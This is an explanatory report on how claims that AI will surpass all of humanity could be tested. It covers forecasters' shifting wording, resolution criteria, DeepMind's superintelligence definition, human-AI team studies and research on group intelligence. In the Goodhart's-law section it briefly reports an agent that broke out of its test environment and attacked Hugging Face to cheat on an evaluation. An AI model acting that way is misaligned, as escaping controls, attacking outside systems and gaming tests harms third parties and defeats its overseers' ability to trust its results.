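# How to measure whether AI exceeds the intelligence of all humanity

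## The claims, and what makes a claim testable

Artificial intelligence (AI) has beaten individual people at particular tasks for decades. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the result was clear because the rules of chess determine who wins. Some heads of AI companies now forecast that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined, and they give dates. But there is no accepted test for comparing one machine, or all machines, with eight billion people, and without one nobody can tell whether such a forecast has come true.

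### The forecasts

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock asked Elon Musk, whose AI business makes the chatbot Grok, to look ten or twenty years ahead. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk said there might be "AI that is smarter than any human by the end of this year", and that it would come "no later than next year". He added that, probably by 2030 or 2031, "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively".

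Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a different forecast a month later at a summit in India. "If we are right", he said, by the end of 2028 "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside inside ..." than outside, according to The Core. Outlook Business reports that Altman described superintelligence as a system that could run a major company better than any executive, or outdo top scientists at research, and conceded that the projections could be wrong.

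The futurist Ray Kurzweil preceded both by two decades. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people would merge with computers around 2045. He also wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He estimated that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second and that there are about 10^10 people, which gives humanity a total of 10^26 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s and the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times humanity's total.

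Musk, Altman and Kurzweil were forecasting different things. Musk's "smarter than any human" is about quality of thought, Altman's sentence is about whether data centres hold more than half of a total, and Kurzweil's is about a multiple of a total. Any one of these forecasts could come true without the others. Suppose data centres ran a hundred billion copies of a competent clerk. On most ways of counting, they would hold more intellectual capacity than the human race, though no copy would be smarter than a good physicist. Or suppose one machine surpassed every living person at everything, but cost so much that its owners could run only fifty copies. Musk's forecast would then be true and Altman's false. Altman's wording also counts phones, laptops and robots as "outside" data centres, so it doesn't compare data centres with the human race alone.

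Musk's forecast about humanity as a whole is harder to classify, because Musk keeps rewording it. In April 2024, in remarks that Marcus (2026) quotes at length in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Musk said "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would overtake all humans in five years. This is a claim about a total, but nobody has defined what is being totaled. At Davos, Musk used the word "smarter". In July 2026, Musk told The Economist that "AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", as quoted by Bersin in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*. This is also a claim about a total, but Musk then said there would be nothing AI couldn't do better than people, "apart from being human, perhaps", which is a claim about every single task.

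| When Musk spoke | Beyond any one human | Beyond all humanity |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | around the end of 2025 | 2029 |
| January 2026 | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | – | about 2031 |
| August 2026 | end of 2027, for "anything digital" | – |

Musk's predicted date for AI surpassing all of humanity has stayed about five years away. In the 27 months between the April 2024 and July 2026 interviews, the date moved later by about the same amount. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, compares the 2024 forecast with the August 2026 post and concludes that Musk merely pushed the date from 2025 to 2027. The delay is clear for "smarter than any human", since Musk used nearly the same words in 2024 and at Davos. It is harder to prove for humanity as a whole, because "sentient compute", "smarter" and "the sum" are different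 quantities, and a forecaster could revise one forecast without changing the others.

Journalists have made the claims even less precise when repeating them. Fortune (2024) reported the "sentient compute" remark as AI being smarter than every human on earth, which could mean smarter than each person individually. The Forum's own live blog, *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), shortened "2030 or 2031" to "By 2030". Musk's August post was about AI doing anything digital "at a superhuman level", but *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (Free Press Journal, 2026) changed this to matching or exceeding people across nearly all digital work. When Altman repeated the 2028 forecast in March, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported it as "cognitive capacity". Such small changes can determine whether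 a forecast proves right. If AI passes humanity in June 2031, Musk's Davos forecast will have been right, but the live blog's version will have been wrong.

The nearest deadline is the end of 2026, which Musk named at Davos and which is less than four weeks away as of 5 December. In a sense, Musk has already declared it met. On 22 November he posted that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", a post reproduced in *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026). Marcus had written in September that machines still struggled with "a zillion things" smart people can do, including writing novels worth a Pulitzer Prize and not making things up. Both can keep making these claims through 2027 because they have never agreed on a test. Marcus says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply. Marcus does have a list of ten sample challenges, which he put to the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the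 end of 2024. In September he put the number that AI had solved at "approximately zero".

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of cognitive work a person can do. Molla, in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, calls AGI "a squishy term" and notes that Musk typically uses it for technology smarter than the smartest human. Other writers would call that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI well above human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Authors differ on whether ASI must exceed the best individual or a large group. The next section covers that disagreement, including Google DeepMind's definition.

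In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain, he writes, could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees, a gap that more time or more chimpanzees would not close.

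Humanity is a collective intelligence, with firms, universities and a written record, so Musk's 2030 forecast is a much stronger claim than his 2026 one. Altman's forecast could come true through speed and number of copies, with no gain in quality. Bostrom doubted that quantity can always make up for quality, because one genius can write a great novel that an office building full of hacks would never produce. He also argued that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so all three could achieve the same things in the long run. That is little help in judging a forecast with a deadline, since the other forms may arrive too late.

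The singularity is a separate event, and its start would not establish that AI had exceeded the intelligence of all humanity. Definitions of it also differ. Axios's *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Fortune (2026) describes a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control. Brian Jackson, of the research firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it would take an AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Musk and Altman both said in July 2026 that the singularity had begun. Yet around the start of September, in an interview that Marcus quotes, Altman said only that a short-term path to superintelligence "may happen", so by his usage the singularity can begin before superintelligence exists. Axios's definition also allows this, because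 a machine could speed up AI research a great deal and still be worse than people at much else.

### What a testable claim needs

Resolution criteria are the written rules for judging a forecasting question true or false. "Paris will be hot next summer" has no such criteria, while "The Montsouris weather station in Paris will record at least 40.0°C on some day in June, July or August 2027" specifies an instrument, a threshold and a period. Forecasters already use such criteria for questions about AI, which a later section examines. Agreeing on a test in general terms is not enough. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on the test for the singularity but disagreed about whether AI had met it.

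Decision analysts have a check for wording, the clairvoyance test, which goes back to Ronald Howard of Stanford University. Imagine someone who knows every future fact. Could that person answer your question without asking what you meant? For the Paris thermometer, yes. Now try "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively by the end of 2031". The clairvoyant knows every exam score, every theorem and every company's accounts for 2031, and still has to ask:

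- Does "AI" mean the best single system, or all of them working together?
- Are the people allowed to use AI themselves?
- If AI is better at mathematics and worse at raising children, which side is smarter?

Altman's forecast fails for a different reason. The clairvoyant could list every chip inside the data centres and every person outside them, but would have no common unit for adding them up.

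Answering the question about mathematics and children requires an aggregation rule, which turns results on many tasks into one verdict. The rule might require AI to win at every task, on average, or at some stated share of tasks. Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that intelligence has many dimensions, that AI has advanced far along some and little along others, and that there will probably be no single moment of overtaking. An article from the University of Sydney makes a similar point about AI that vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others a child can manage. If AI must win at every task, one persistent failure can delay the date indefinitely, even if the task is trivial. An average can hide a dozen failures behind an enormous lead in a few fields. Musk's phrase about there being nothing AI can't do better implies the every-task rule,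 which is the hardest to meet, but "the sum of human intelligence", from the same answer, implies something closer to a total.

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be about the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. A spelling test, for example, can be precise and repeatable but a poor guide to whether someone writes well. Similarly, anyone could check whether the world's data centres draw more power in 2028 than eight billion human brains, which use 160 gigawatts at about 20 watts each, but we would learn very little about intelligence from the answer. Exams written for people have a subtler problem. A high mark in a law exam is evidence that a person can do legal work because the two tend to go together among people. Somebody has to establish that link afresh for a machine. Some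 critics would accept no test at all. Bersin objects that "intelligence" is a loaded word and that it is about being human, in which case AI cannot, by definition, exceed us at it.

Tests also differ in the kind of number they produce. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales in 1946, and the three types that matter here differ in how much you can do with the numbers.

- **Ordinal** scales give order and nothing else. Second place in a race beats third, and the gap might be a second or an hour.
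- **Interval** scales also give meaning to differences. Chess ratings come close: a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91 per game, for beginners and champions alike. The zero is arbitrary, so you can replace every value x with ax + b, for any positive a, and lose nothing.
- **Ratio** scales have a true zero, as length and money do. The only harmless change is a change of unit, from x to ax.

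The ratio between two scores stays the same when the unit changes, because ax/ay = x/y, but not when the zero point moves, because (ax + b)/(ay + b) depends on b. For example, IQ test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15, so a person at 140 seems to have twice the intelligence of a person at 70. If they had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same results would give these two people scores of about 767 and 300, a ratio of nearly 2.6.

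"A thousand times smarter" means nothing until the speaker names a quantity with a true zero, such as calculations per second or problems solved per day, and then the claim is about calculations or problems. "Smarter than any human" needs only an ordinal scale, because it only requires AI to rank first. "More than half of the world's intellectual capacity" and "the sum of human intelligence" both require adding people together. IQ scores can't be used for this: eight billion scores averaging 100 add up to 800 billion, but the total is meaningless because the 100 was set by convention. Kurzweil's billion is a valid ratio of calculations per second. Its weakness is that it treats calculations as intelligence, which is a problem of construct validity that no scale can fix.

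A good resolution rule has to withstand manipulation by parties with an interest in the result. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, a hospital under pressure to cut its average waiting time can do so by turning away difficult cases. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to try to cheat on an internal evaluation. A famous test of whether AI had surpassed humanity would attract far more effort to game it, from developers as well as their models. Forecasters can also have a financial stake in the verdict. Marcus thinks Musk's predictions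 serve to drive up share prices, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that his choice to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

The possible measures include tests of group intelligence, single scores for machine capability, and totals of computation and output. This report discusses Altman's "intellectual capacity" under the last of these. Other measures test AI on paid work, in contests against organised groups of people, or on problems that specialists have published as unsolved. All of these measures depend on which people represent humanity and what tools they can use.

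## Defining the human side of the comparison

The comparator specifies which people the AI is compared with, how they are organised, and what tools, time and money they have. At least four comparators fit the phrase "all of humanity".

### Individuals, totals, groups and institutions

| Comparator | What AI has to beat | Where the human score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual on each task | a different champion for every task | competitions, exams, records |
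| Sum of everyone's work | the total output of eight billion people | counts of hours or output |
| Best group that could be organised | an ideal team, of whatever size suits the task | an estimate, because nobody has assembled the team |
| Institutions as they perform | real firms, laboratories and governments, delays and mistakes included | their track record |

The four differ because tasks combine people's efforts in different ways. The University of Oregon's *Task performance* summarises how social psychologists classify tasks on this basis. On an additive task, such as lifting boats, every extra person helps. On a disjunctive task, the group should do as well as its best member, provided it can tell who that is. On a conjunctive task, the weakest member sets the result. Real groups often fall short of what their members could achieve together, a shortfall psychologists call process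 loss.

A hypothetical example shows how population size affects the best individual and the total. Suppose an ability is normally distributed, and compare a city of a million people with a world of eight billion. One person in a million scores more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and one in eight billion scores more than 6.33. These are slightly low estimates of the top scores in the city and the world. On a scale with 15 points per standard deviation, like IQ, the world's top scorer leads the city's by about 24 points. The world also has 8,000 times as much labour as the city.

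The best score rises slowly as the population grows because extreme scores are rare. Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound for the expected best of N people, √(2 ln N) standard deviations, and the logarithm and the square root both slow its growth. You would need nearly nine trillion people, about a thousand times as many as are alive, to expect a best score one standard deviation above the world's.

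The relevant comparator depends on the task. Eight thousand cities can label 8,000 times as many photographs as one city. But if a proof requires a mathematician six standard deviations above the mean, only about eight people in the world can find it, and nearly all of the 8,000 cities have nobody who can. AI could pass either comparator without passing the other, as with Musk's and Altman's forecasts. The exact figures are unreliable because nobody has checked that any real ability follows the bell curve that far out.

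"The best individual on each task" describes many people, not one. In Branwen's simulations with 193 people, two abilities had to correlate at about 0.92 before there was an even chance that the same person came top in both. Among a million people, this is close to impossible even at a correlation of 0.95. Musk's "smarter than any human" could mean that AI beats each person on overall ability. Beating the best person at every task is much harder, and an AI could have higher overall ability than anyone while still losing to a different specialist on each task.

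The other two comparators differ by process loss, which is the performance a group loses to delays and poor coordination. If a planning office takes eight months to issue a permit because the file sits in a queue, an AI that does the work in a day has outperformed the office, but a dozen competent people in one room might have done so too. Institutions as they actually perform are therefore the lower bar, though they have real records to compare against. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets the higher bar. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms "collective human expertise", at feats that no collection of humans could manage, but it doesn't specify how many people are in the collection, what tools they have or how long they get.

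### DeepMind's 2010 group

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, fill in those details. They define ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. By a collective they mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". The definition thus takes the higher of the first and third comparators. They then make the bar more concrete. An ASI must at least reliably outperform a hypothetical group that has:

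- tens of thousands of well-coordinated people at expert level
- ten years to work on a single problem or task
- the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010.

The ASI must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which gives it a year at most.

Thirty thousand people working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years. Genewein and colleagues liken the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Its size is imprecise, since they refer to thousands of experts rather than tens of thousands in the summary at the end of their report. By headcount, eight billion people could form more than 250,000 such groups, each with its own problem. An AI that could take on only one problem at a time might satisfy DeepMind's definition and still do far less than the world does in a year.

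The words "virtually all tasks" make generality a requirement, so a machine that beat the group only at chess or protein folding would not qualify. Genewein and colleagues loosely tie this generality to the Legg–Hutter score, an average over all computable tasks that a later section explains.

The human baseline is fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, the report points out, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. If that counted, no forecast of superintelligence could ever come true. Fixing the baseline at a stated date and level of technology keeps it from improving as people gain better AI. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group starting from 2010 could not build an ASI within the ten years it is given.

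Failing to date the human comparator causes problems even when measuring AI that falls well short of ASI. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this when timing experienced programmers with and without AI. In its first experiment, in early 2025, AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. METR began a second in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

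In the second experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. As more people refuse to work without AI, it becomes harder to collect a baseline of unaided human work.

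Fixing the baseline at one date changes the question, however. An AI that outperforms the people of 2010 might still lose to the people of 2031, who will have help from other AI systems. Musk didn't specify in his Davos forecast which people he meant.

### Scoring a group that cannot meet

Nobody can convene the 2010 group, because even if 30,000 experts agreed to give up ten years, they couldn't forget what they have learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition leads to "completely impractical benchmarks", and that people might not recognise an ASI if they had one. So a forecaster who uses the definition has to infer how well the group would have done.

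One way to estimate the group's score is to choose a problem that a research field worked on through the 2010s and use what the field had achieved by 2020. The real field was less well coordinated than the imaginary one, which biases the estimate downward, but it also received a decade of new computers and instruments from everyone else, which biases the estimate upward. The AI also has an unfair advantage, because the training data for a model trained in 2026 probably includes the field's results.

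Keeping those results from the model is difficult. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that propose research ideas. The system could retrieve only papers published before 1 January 2026, and later papers served as its targets. The paper acknowledges that nobody can fully control what a model already holds in its parameters. As a check, it reports giving each of five models the titles of ten of the later papers and asking what was in them. It does not treat the results of this check as proof that no model held information about any target.

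Another approach is to apply the same cutoff date to the machine as to the people. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained on historical text, and a test for leaks from later years that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If the model can recall events from after its cutoff, its training data contains modern text. The test can miss some leaks, because a correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a modern account.

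Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a test of this kind in 2025, which *From AGI to ASI* quotes. He asked whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said that 2025 systems could not. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so a model trained only on text up to 1913 could attempt something close to this. A failure would be hard to interpret because developers have far less text from before 1913 than they use to train a modern model. Hassabis's test also compares the machine with one exceptional person rather than with all of humanity.

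Forecasters could instead settle for a smaller group that can actually meet. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares AI with vetted ensembles of human experts, on the same tasks and under the same price caps. For each family of tasks, the ensemble's average quality is subtracted from the AI's, and the difference is divided by its standard error:

margin = (AI quality − human quality) / standard error of the difference

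A margin of at least 2, for example, counts as a win, and superintelligence requires a win in every family tested. Anyone with the money could run this test, but no sponsor is likely to pay 30,000 experts for ten years. In practice, the ensembles would be small and the standard much lower than DeepMind's. The scale also allows the best automated system to replace the experts, in which case the test would no longer compare AI with people.

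### The human obsolescence definition

Genewein and colleagues also mention a definition that needs no frozen date. Under "human obsolescence," as they call it, a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They prefer the 2010 group for two reasons. First, obsolescence sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, because people working with AI might keep improving its results long after it had surpassed the 2010 group. Second, they say the definition invites the mistaken conclusion that people are no longer needed, when it would still take people to use the ASI to produce things that people find useful, even if they could no longer add any cognitive work.

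This definition is practical because researchers can test it on living people with current tools. An ideal team of the people and the AI would use whichever answer was better, so it would never score lower than either did alone. If the team scored the same as the AI, the AI would be at least as good as the people. That wouldn't show that the AI was better, let alone ten times faster. But a real team that works together badly might score no higher than the AI even when its human members know things the AI doesn't.

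Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) discusses an example in which the AI was right 73% of the time, the person 55%, and the two together 69%.

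*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that whether teaming people with AI improved performance depended most on which was better alone. Teams gained 0.46 over people alone where people were better, and lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone where the AI was better. Most of these experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's language models, so the results may not hold for current systems.

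A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the data, this time only from experiments with generative AI. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). Teams did better when people and AI took on different parts of a task.

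The 0.35 is less reliable than the 0.53. It comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself, and those results varied a great deal. The agents also included only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so the newest models are probably missing. When people working with an AI do worse than the better of the two alone, that doesn't prove people are obsolete, because in some cases the AI may have misled people who would have done better without it.

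Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the conditions under which a team can beat its AI. Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose that the team always accepts an answer on which the person and the AI agree. From their definitions it follows that

team accuracy − AI accuracy = P(person rightly overrules AI) − P(person wrongly overrules AI)

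Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. A radiologist who corrects 20 of its mistakes but also overturns 30 of its correct readings lowers the total to 890. If the AI improves to 990, the radiologist has only ten mistakes left to catch and 990 correct readings that could be wrongly overturned. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it at all.

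People can still improve on a machine's answers if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. Groups with several people and several models did best. Such groups are closer to DeepMind's "large group of humans" than one person checking one machine is, but still far from it.

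Practice may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had neglected features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. When participants got both that feedback and the AI's explanations, teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone. When participants got explanations without feedback, teams tended to do worse than that. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences might explain the result.

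On this evidence, people are not yet obsolete in every kind of work, but the average experiment is a poor test of whether they are. Someone could appear to show obsolescence today by pairing a strong model with untrained volunteers. A fair test would need experienced people and a sensible division of labour. The human side would then again be the best group that could be organised, and it is hard to know how good that group would be.

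### Models made from human writing

Both of DeepMind's definitions treat AI and people as separate competitors. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans reject that view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that a large model, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, is a way for people to use what other people have learned. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

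Shalizi (2025) calls such models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi say it is a category error to see them as developing into self-motivated agents. If this view is right, AI is more like a library of human writing than a separate mind, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is smarter than humanity.

The objection changes who gets credit for a machine's performance, but it doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms people. Farrell and colleagues cite Friedrich Hayek's argument that market prices summarise economic relations too complex for anyone to grasp, yet few people would call a market smarter than humanity for that reason. A forecast that AI will outperform people can still come true, but a forecast that it will exceed "the sum of human intelligence" counts some intelligence twice, since much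 of that sum is inside the machine.

Farrell and colleagues go further, writing that large models have no conception of truth and falsity and that scaling will not turn them into intelligent agents. Whether or not they are right, the models can do more than retrieve existing knowledge. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that while they were working on their paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Searching the literature would not have produced that counterexample.

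Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of regulatory activity. They counted a discovery when a model exactly reproduced a target from data that appeared after its knowledge cutoff. The models made more discoveries when their training data contained more "monofacts", which are facts that occur exactly once.

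The reasoning comes from a method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more they haven't seen. In the same way, a well-calibrated model trained on many facts that each appear only once gives more probability to statements absent from its training data. Some of those statements are discoveries and the rest are hallucinations. If each plausible new statement has an even chance of being true, the model should produce about one falsehood for every discovery. So models can go beyond what people have written, but how far depends partly on that writing.

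Human concepts may set a harder limit on AI. *From AGI to ASI* discusses an "abstraction barrier", coauthor Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. If the hypothesis holds, AI's lead over people might come only from speed and memory. They leave the question open, and add that large groups of such AIs might still reach ASI.

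People inherit most of their concepts too. The physicists in the 2010 group didn't invent calculus, and DeepMind's definition lets them use textbooks. If inherited knowledge counts as theirs, it should also count as the model's, as long as both sides have access to the same knowledge. But under DeepMind's definition, the people have only what was known by 2010, while the AI can train on whatever people have discovered since, which by 2031 would amount to two decades of extra human work. The simplest remedy is to use problems that are still unsolved when the test begins, so that the AI can't find the answers in its training data even though it will have newer methods.

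## Tests of group intelligence

Nobody can assemble the best possible human group, so a score that predicted how well a group would do would be useful. Since 2010, psychologists have tried to build one by adapting the method behind IQ tests. They call it c, for collective intelligence, by analogy with g, the general factor that IQ tests measure in individuals. The c factor is the closest thing psychology has to an IQ for groups, but researchers disagree about whether it exists.

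### How a general factor is extracted

The idea of g goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. A pupil with high marks in botany, for example, is more likely than average to have high marks in mathematics.

To look for the same pattern in groups, researchers need many groups and many tasks. They enter the results in a grid, with a row for each group and a column for each task. Then they convert each result to a standard score, z, which is the number of standard deviations by which the group beat or missed the average for that task. Next they correlate every pair of columns. If the groups that brainstorm well also tend to solve puzzles well, those two columns have a positive correlation. Finally, software finds the weights w for which

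c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

captures as much of the variation between groups as one number can. This weighted sum is the first factor. (A stricter version of the method counts only the variation that the tasks share.)

If all k tasks had the same positive correlation r with one another, the first factor would account for this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tasks have an average correlation of 0.28, the first factor explains about 42% of the variance in scores. It would explain 20% even if the tasks were unrelated, because each task contributes a fifth of the total variance. A share of 40% is therefore weaker evidence of a common ability than it seems, especially when the test has only three or four tasks.

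### The 2010 experiments

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles from an IQ test, made joint moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text into a shared document.

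The average correlation between tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. Under a standard check against random data, a genuine factor for five tasks had to account for more than about 28%, so only the first qualified. In a second study, with 152 groups, the first two factors accounted for 44% and 20%. In individual IQ tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 50%.

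A factor is of little use unless it predicts performance outside its own test. At the end of the first study, each group played checkers against a computer. The group's result had a correlation of 0.52 with c and 0.18 with the average IQ of its members. The final task in the second study was to design a building. IQ predicted how well 63 people did when they worked alone (0.33), but a group's average IQ did not significantly predict how well the group did.

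Across both studies, c had only a weak correlation with members' average IQ (0.15) and with the IQ of the highest scorer (0.19). Three other things had somewhat stronger correlations:

- **Social sensitivity** (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes.
- **Equal turn-taking.** The more unevenly members shared the speaking turns, the lower the group's c (−0.41). Only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded this.
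- **The share of women** (0.23), largely because women did better on the test of social sensitivity.

Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, c, which predicted performance on tasks outside the test. On average, the tasks correlated at 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. How well a group collaborated was the best predictor of its c, followed by the skill of its members and then by its composition. However, all 22 studies came from the same circle of researchers and used the same online set of tests, and only about half of them had been published.

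### The dispute over c

In LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better*, information systems researchers Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe following the 2010 procedure with groups that could communicate only by text. They first gave four tasks to 91 people working alone and found a general factor, which correlated with a standard intelligence test. They then gave the same tasks to 324 people in 86 groups, who used Gmail chat. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no general factor emerged from any combination of three or more tasks. They concluded that collective intelligence depends on the setting.

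*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) had already reported the opposite: a general factor both in groups that met face to face and in groups that used text chat. The two experiments also show that the share of variance explained by the first factor can be misleading. It was 41% in the 36 text-chat groups of the 2014 study, where every correlation was positive, and 42% in Barlow and Dennis's 86 groups, where half the correlations were negative. A first factor with that many negative correlations contrasts groups that are good at some tasks with groups that are good at others, so it can't be a general ability.

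Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed data from six samples totaling 487 groups. They argued that the factor was too weakly related to many of the tasks to be called "general". They also used simulations to show that differences between individual members could produce most of the variation that the tasks seemed to share. Groups with harder-working members, for instance, will do better at every task even if working together adds nothing. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé says instead that leadership, communication and decision-making each affect a team's results, and that no single factor can replace them.

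Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the correlations, and that the data did not support the idea that members' effort and ability had inflated them. They agreed that the tests needed improvement. The objection about weak correlations is also weaker than it seems, because IQ tests have some weak and negative correlations too. By a common rule of thumb, a factor should explain at least half the variance in the tasks that define it. Across eight samples, c explained only 30% on average, but g also explained 30% when 85 students took an individual IQ test.

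Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accept that groups have a general factor but think it is just the intelligence of their members. Their *Smart groups of smart people* (2017) reports three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Woolley's team had reported a correlation of 0.15, which implies that individual IQ explains about 2%. Bates and Gupta also found that scores on the test with photographs of eyes had no influence on the general factor.

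Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, compared the two explanations by pooling the available studies. The correlation between c and later group tasks was 0.26, against 0.06 for members' average IQ. That looks like a victory for c, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- A correlation of 0.26 means that c accounts for about 7% of the differences between groups on a new task.
- Three earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more kinds of group work, put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at about 0.28.
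- Woolley and her collaborators had produced all but one of the studies behind the 0.26.
- All their attempts to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed wholly or in part.
- About 80% of the samples were too small to detect correlations of this size reliably.

In a newer independent study, *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. They interpret the two factors as group versions of fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge). With only 29 groups, the study is weak evidence for any particular factor structure.

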